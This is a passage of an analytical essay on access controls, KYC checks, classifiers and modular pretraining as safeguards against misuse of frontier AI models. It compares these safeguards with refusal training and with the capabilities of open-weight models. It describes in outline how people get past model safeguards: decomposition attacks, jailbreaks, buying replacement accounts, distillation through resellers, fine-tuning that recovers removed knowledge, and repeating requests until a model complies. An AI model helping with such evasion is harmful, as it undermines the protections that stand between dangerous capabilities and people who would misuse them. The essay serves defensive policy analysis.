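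Resale is harder for one company to stop, because resellers and labs can switch to other providers. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers compare what they see, which could reveal a campaign spread thinly across all of them. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That would make stolen data less useful even if the account stayed open, but a wrongly suspected customer might get worse answers without knowing why. Neither measure can recover transcripts that a reseller has already sold.

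The hardware keys that Daybreak requires guard against stolen logins, and OpenAI's network allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber guards against stolen API keys. But a reseller or contractor with their own hardware key can still let others use the account, and the allowlist wouldn't necessarily stop someone already inside an approved supplier's systems.

The Mythos Preview incident shows that providers need better supplier security. A provider can limit which of a supplier's employees may reach a restricted model, monitor each person's use, and remove their access when the work is finished. It also has to check permission at the model itself, so that someone who guesses the model's address still can't use it. Anthropic later limited the number of users per customer organization, which reduces how many people could leak access but doesn't cover contractors who reach the model through Anthropic's own suppliers.

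## How much do access controls add to refusal training and classifiers?

Defending access controls against false accounts and resale is worthwhile only if the controls stop some misuse that refusal training and classifiers would miss. The main reason to expect them to do so is that the text of a dual-use request doesn't show who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone trying to make a virus that escapes the immune system.

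A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because the user also supplies any clues it could find in the rest of the conversation. For example, an attacker can claim to work at a vaccine laboratory. Wybitul therefore wants providers to use evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity document or a biosafety certificate.

### Wybitul's framework

A provider would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, with help from experts, then decide what proof a user needs to access each one. In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification. He puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. The check would mainly leave a record for investigators and deter people who don't want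 their names attached to their questions.

As the model writes an answer, a classifier categorizes it. If the user lacks the right credentials and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system might let the model finish, then log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it. Repeated violations could lead to tighter restrictions. The framework still needs a classifier, but it only has to recognize the subject of an answer, which should be easier than inferring the user's intent.

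Wybitul expects the framework to help most against decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. A model would probably refuse to explain how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, but it might answer a series of ordinary questions, including one about surface proteins, that together provide the same information. If those questions require a certificate, careful wording alone won't get them answered.

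Splitting a task seems to be effective. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) scored how actionable models' answers were when a simulated fraudster asked for help over several turns. The gap between the most and least effective ways of splitting the task was 2.86 on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.03 for the choice of jailbreak. The choice of AI model mattered more, with a gap of 4.82. These results are for fraud and may not apply to biology.

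Identity checks could also help a provider link a user's separate questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers defenses that examine a user's activity across many sessions. These defenses need a stable identifier for each user, such as an account, so they work badly if an attacker can use a new account for every few questions. Stronger identity or payment checks make accounts harder to replace and the histories more complete. But if someone splits their questions between different companies' models, no single provider will see the whole history.

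The framework also won't work well for some tasks. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that honest researchers also need. The provider would then have to either require credentials for ordinary science or allow those steps.

### What would it cost honest users?

When a model already refuses a request, verification gives honest users an alternative to accepting the refusal. Wybitul argues that this need not reduce safety if the checks are strict enough. But stopping decomposition attacks means requiring verification for some questions that models now answer without it, which is a drawback for honest users.

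To estimate how often access controls could burden users, Wybitul imagined a badly calibrated system that required verification for every query related to pathogens. He used a dataset of 1 million anonymized conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans, grouped by topic, and searched the topic names for word fragments such as "virus", "genom" and "infect". The matching topics made up 0.85% of conversations. A similar search for any biology topic matched 2.98%. For comparison, he notes that Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse around 0.5% of queries.

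The estimate is rough. Some search terms, such as "neuro", have little to do with pathogens, which makes the figure too high, but the dataset leaves out companies that use Claude through the API, where I expect more professional biology. The average also leaves out how unevenly the burden would fall, since most people would never notice the system and a microbiologist might run into it every day. But the microbiologist could verify once and continue working, which isn't possible after a classifier's mistaken refusal.

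Wybitul also warns that linking real names to sensitive questions risks surveillance and leaks, and that classifier errors would send people through checks for questions that aren't sensitive. Some certifications don't exist in every country, so he suggests that providers approve researchers there by hand until they can arrange something better.

### How could a developer measure the difference?

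Wybitul explains why access controls should add something but doesn't measure how much. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer protects the model with refusal training, classifiers, KYC checks, account bans and frequent fixes for newly found jailbreaks.

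In the main evaluation, a red team (people paid to attack the safeguards) tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each person spends getting each answer. The developer tells red teamers when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty to their score. It doesn't ban them, because replacing accounts would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks.

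A second red team measures that penalty by trying to get new accounts past the KYC checks. The testers in this "ban evaluation" can't legally buy stolen identities, so experts have to estimate how much time a criminal would save by doing so.

An invented example shows why the estimate matters. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers, each takes an hour of jailbreaking, and the provider bans the attacker 10 times along the way. The total time is 20 hours plus 10 times the time needed to replace an account:

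| Time to get a new account | Total with 10 bans | Total with no bans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, with no real identity check | About 21 hours | 20 hours |
| 8 hours, with a strict check | 100 hours | 20 hours |
| 30 minutes, by buying an account despite the strict check | 25 hours | 20 hours |

The strict check makes the task take almost five times as long, but most of that added time disappears if the attacker can buy an account. Proxy services have readily replaced banned Claude accounts, so a developer would need evidence about what accounts sell for before relying on the 100-hour figure.

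The last column shows what happens if the classifiers flag nothing. The provider has no reason to ban the attacker, so the attacker never needs a second account, and even the strictest check adds no time after the first signup. Classifiers also deter less when an attacker can replace a banned account in five minutes. How much KYC adds therefore depends on how often the other safeguards catch people, so it makes little sense to give a single number for it.

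The example leaves out at least one effect. People would be more careful with an account that took eight hours to get, so they might be banned less often but spend more time on each answer. Clymer and colleagues' time penalties are meant to give the red team the same incentive to be careful.

### From hours to risk

Extra hours reduce risk only if they make attackers fail or give up. Clymer and colleagues ask experts to estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, *a*; the average damage if an attempt succeeds, *D*; the chance of success after *t* hours of work, *p*(*t*); and how attempts are distributed by the time people are willing to spend, *f*(*t*). The expected yearly damage is then

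*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Safeguards change *p*(*t*). If evading them takes an attacker 100 hours, the attacker needs 300 hours to reach the chance of success they would have had after 200 hours with an unprotected model. Some attackers will have given up by then. To find the risk the model adds, the developer calculates *R* with the protected model and subtracts *R* for a world without the model. It could then find how much KYC checks and bans contribute by repeating the calculation without the delay they cause.

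In the invented example, suppose 60 of 100 would-be attackers would accept 25 extra hours but only 10 would accept 100. A strict KYC check would then stop 50 more people if nobody could buy an account. A developer would have to estimate these numbers for its own case, and Clymer and colleagues warn that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model also counts only time, so it doesn't directly account for an attacker who runs out of money for accounts.

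Access controls are well suited to stopping attacks that take weeks and many requests. In one simulation, someone released a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards, and risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, which was long enough for the developer to fix the problem or restrict access. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, the developer may not be able to react in time. Bans would then be little use, but vetting customers before their first request could still help.

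No provider seems to have published a measurement of how much misuse its KYC checks or bans prevent, although one could be in a model's safety documentation. Totals of banned accounts don't measure this because they leave out how many people came back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed companies' safety policies and found that only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any external verification of their safeguards against misuse, and that both left it optional.

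Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan to combine safety training, monitoring and restrictions on who can use dangerous capabilities. They write that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. This problem applies to other safeguards as well as access controls.

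### Removing the knowledge instead of blocking it

Current programs leave the restricted knowledge in the model, so an unvetted user with a good enough jailbreak can extract it. A provider could avoid this by training a separate model for each kind of customer, leaving out the data those customers shouldn't benefit from, but training several frontier models would be extremely expensive.

Wybitul suggested storing sensitive knowledge in parts of a single model that the provider could switch on for authorized users, but he had no experiments to support the idea. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues have since tested a version called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

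GRAM adds a small module to a language model's layers for each restricted subject. Training on virology text always adjusts the virology module but only sometimes adjusts the shared core, so much of the specialized knowledge ends up in the module. Training on general text sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it. The provider can later switch off the virology module for customers who haven't been approved.

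In their main test on realistic data, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on general web text, code and papers, plus smaller collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They compared GRAM with separate models trained on filtered data and with an "unlearning" method that tries to erase knowledge after training. They then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the restricted material to see how easily the knowledge came back.

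GRAM kept permitted knowledge and lost restricted knowledge nearly as well as the filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted the fine-tuning about as well as they did. Unlearning seemed to work at first, but fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

A more conventional method did about as well as GRAM in this comparison. It trains the core on general data and then adds a small adapter, called a LoRA, for each subject. GRAM did better when the researchers switched on several subjects at once, which generally made the LoRA version worse. This would matter for a customer approved for both virology and cybersecurity.

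GRAM also worked better when some labels were missing. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict restricted text equally well, so a lower score means better removal. With labels on only half the training data, GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its virology knowledge.

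The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the model with subjects removed fell further behind an ordinary model on those subjects but stayed close on the others. This is encouraging, although they trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above, and frontier models are far larger.

Removing a capability should protect against jailbreaks better than blocking it. If the provider has switched off the module that contains the knowledge, a jailbreak has much less to release, and a prompt can't switch the module back on because the switch is outside the model. Roland and colleagues tested fine-tuning rather than jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning is usually a stronger attack because it changes the model itself, but they used a small amount of data and expect that an attacker with much more could recover part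 of the capability even from a filtered model.

There are several other reasons for caution. Virology overlaps with medicine, so it may be impossible to remove the dangerous parts cleanly. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help with an attack. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. And GRAM doesn't determine who should have access, so anyone who took over a vetted virologist's account would get the virology module too.

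### How long does the protection last?

Once an open-weight model can do the same work as a hosted one, an attacker can download it and avoid access controls. The value of restricting a hosted model therefore depends partly on how far behind open-weight models are.

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed models in general ability, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On December 3, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so the gap to the labs' unreleased models may be longer.

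The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, where access controls are most developed. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Mythos Preview, from April, scored 165, and the best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

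The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after they repeated the request a few times.

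AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Glasswing partners found a great many vulnerabilities in their first few months with Mythos Preview. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped.

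On a sceptical reading, the controls burden honest users for little benefit. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He considers GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos, and more than a month after its release he had seen little public evidence of change. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he still largely holds his original view but says he is nervous about it.

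I don't think Lambert's evidence is conclusive. GLM-5.3 scored somewhat below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, and it was released after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to fix software. The delay may partly explain why GLM-5.3's release did so little visible damage.

The sceptics have a stronger case about older capabilities. If an attacker can get the same help from a free model, blocking it on a hosted one mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. A provider could loosen its controls as open-weight models catch up and keep the strict ones for capabilities that only its newest models have. Daybreak already works a little like this, since Blue members get reduced safeguards on GPT-5.5 but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.
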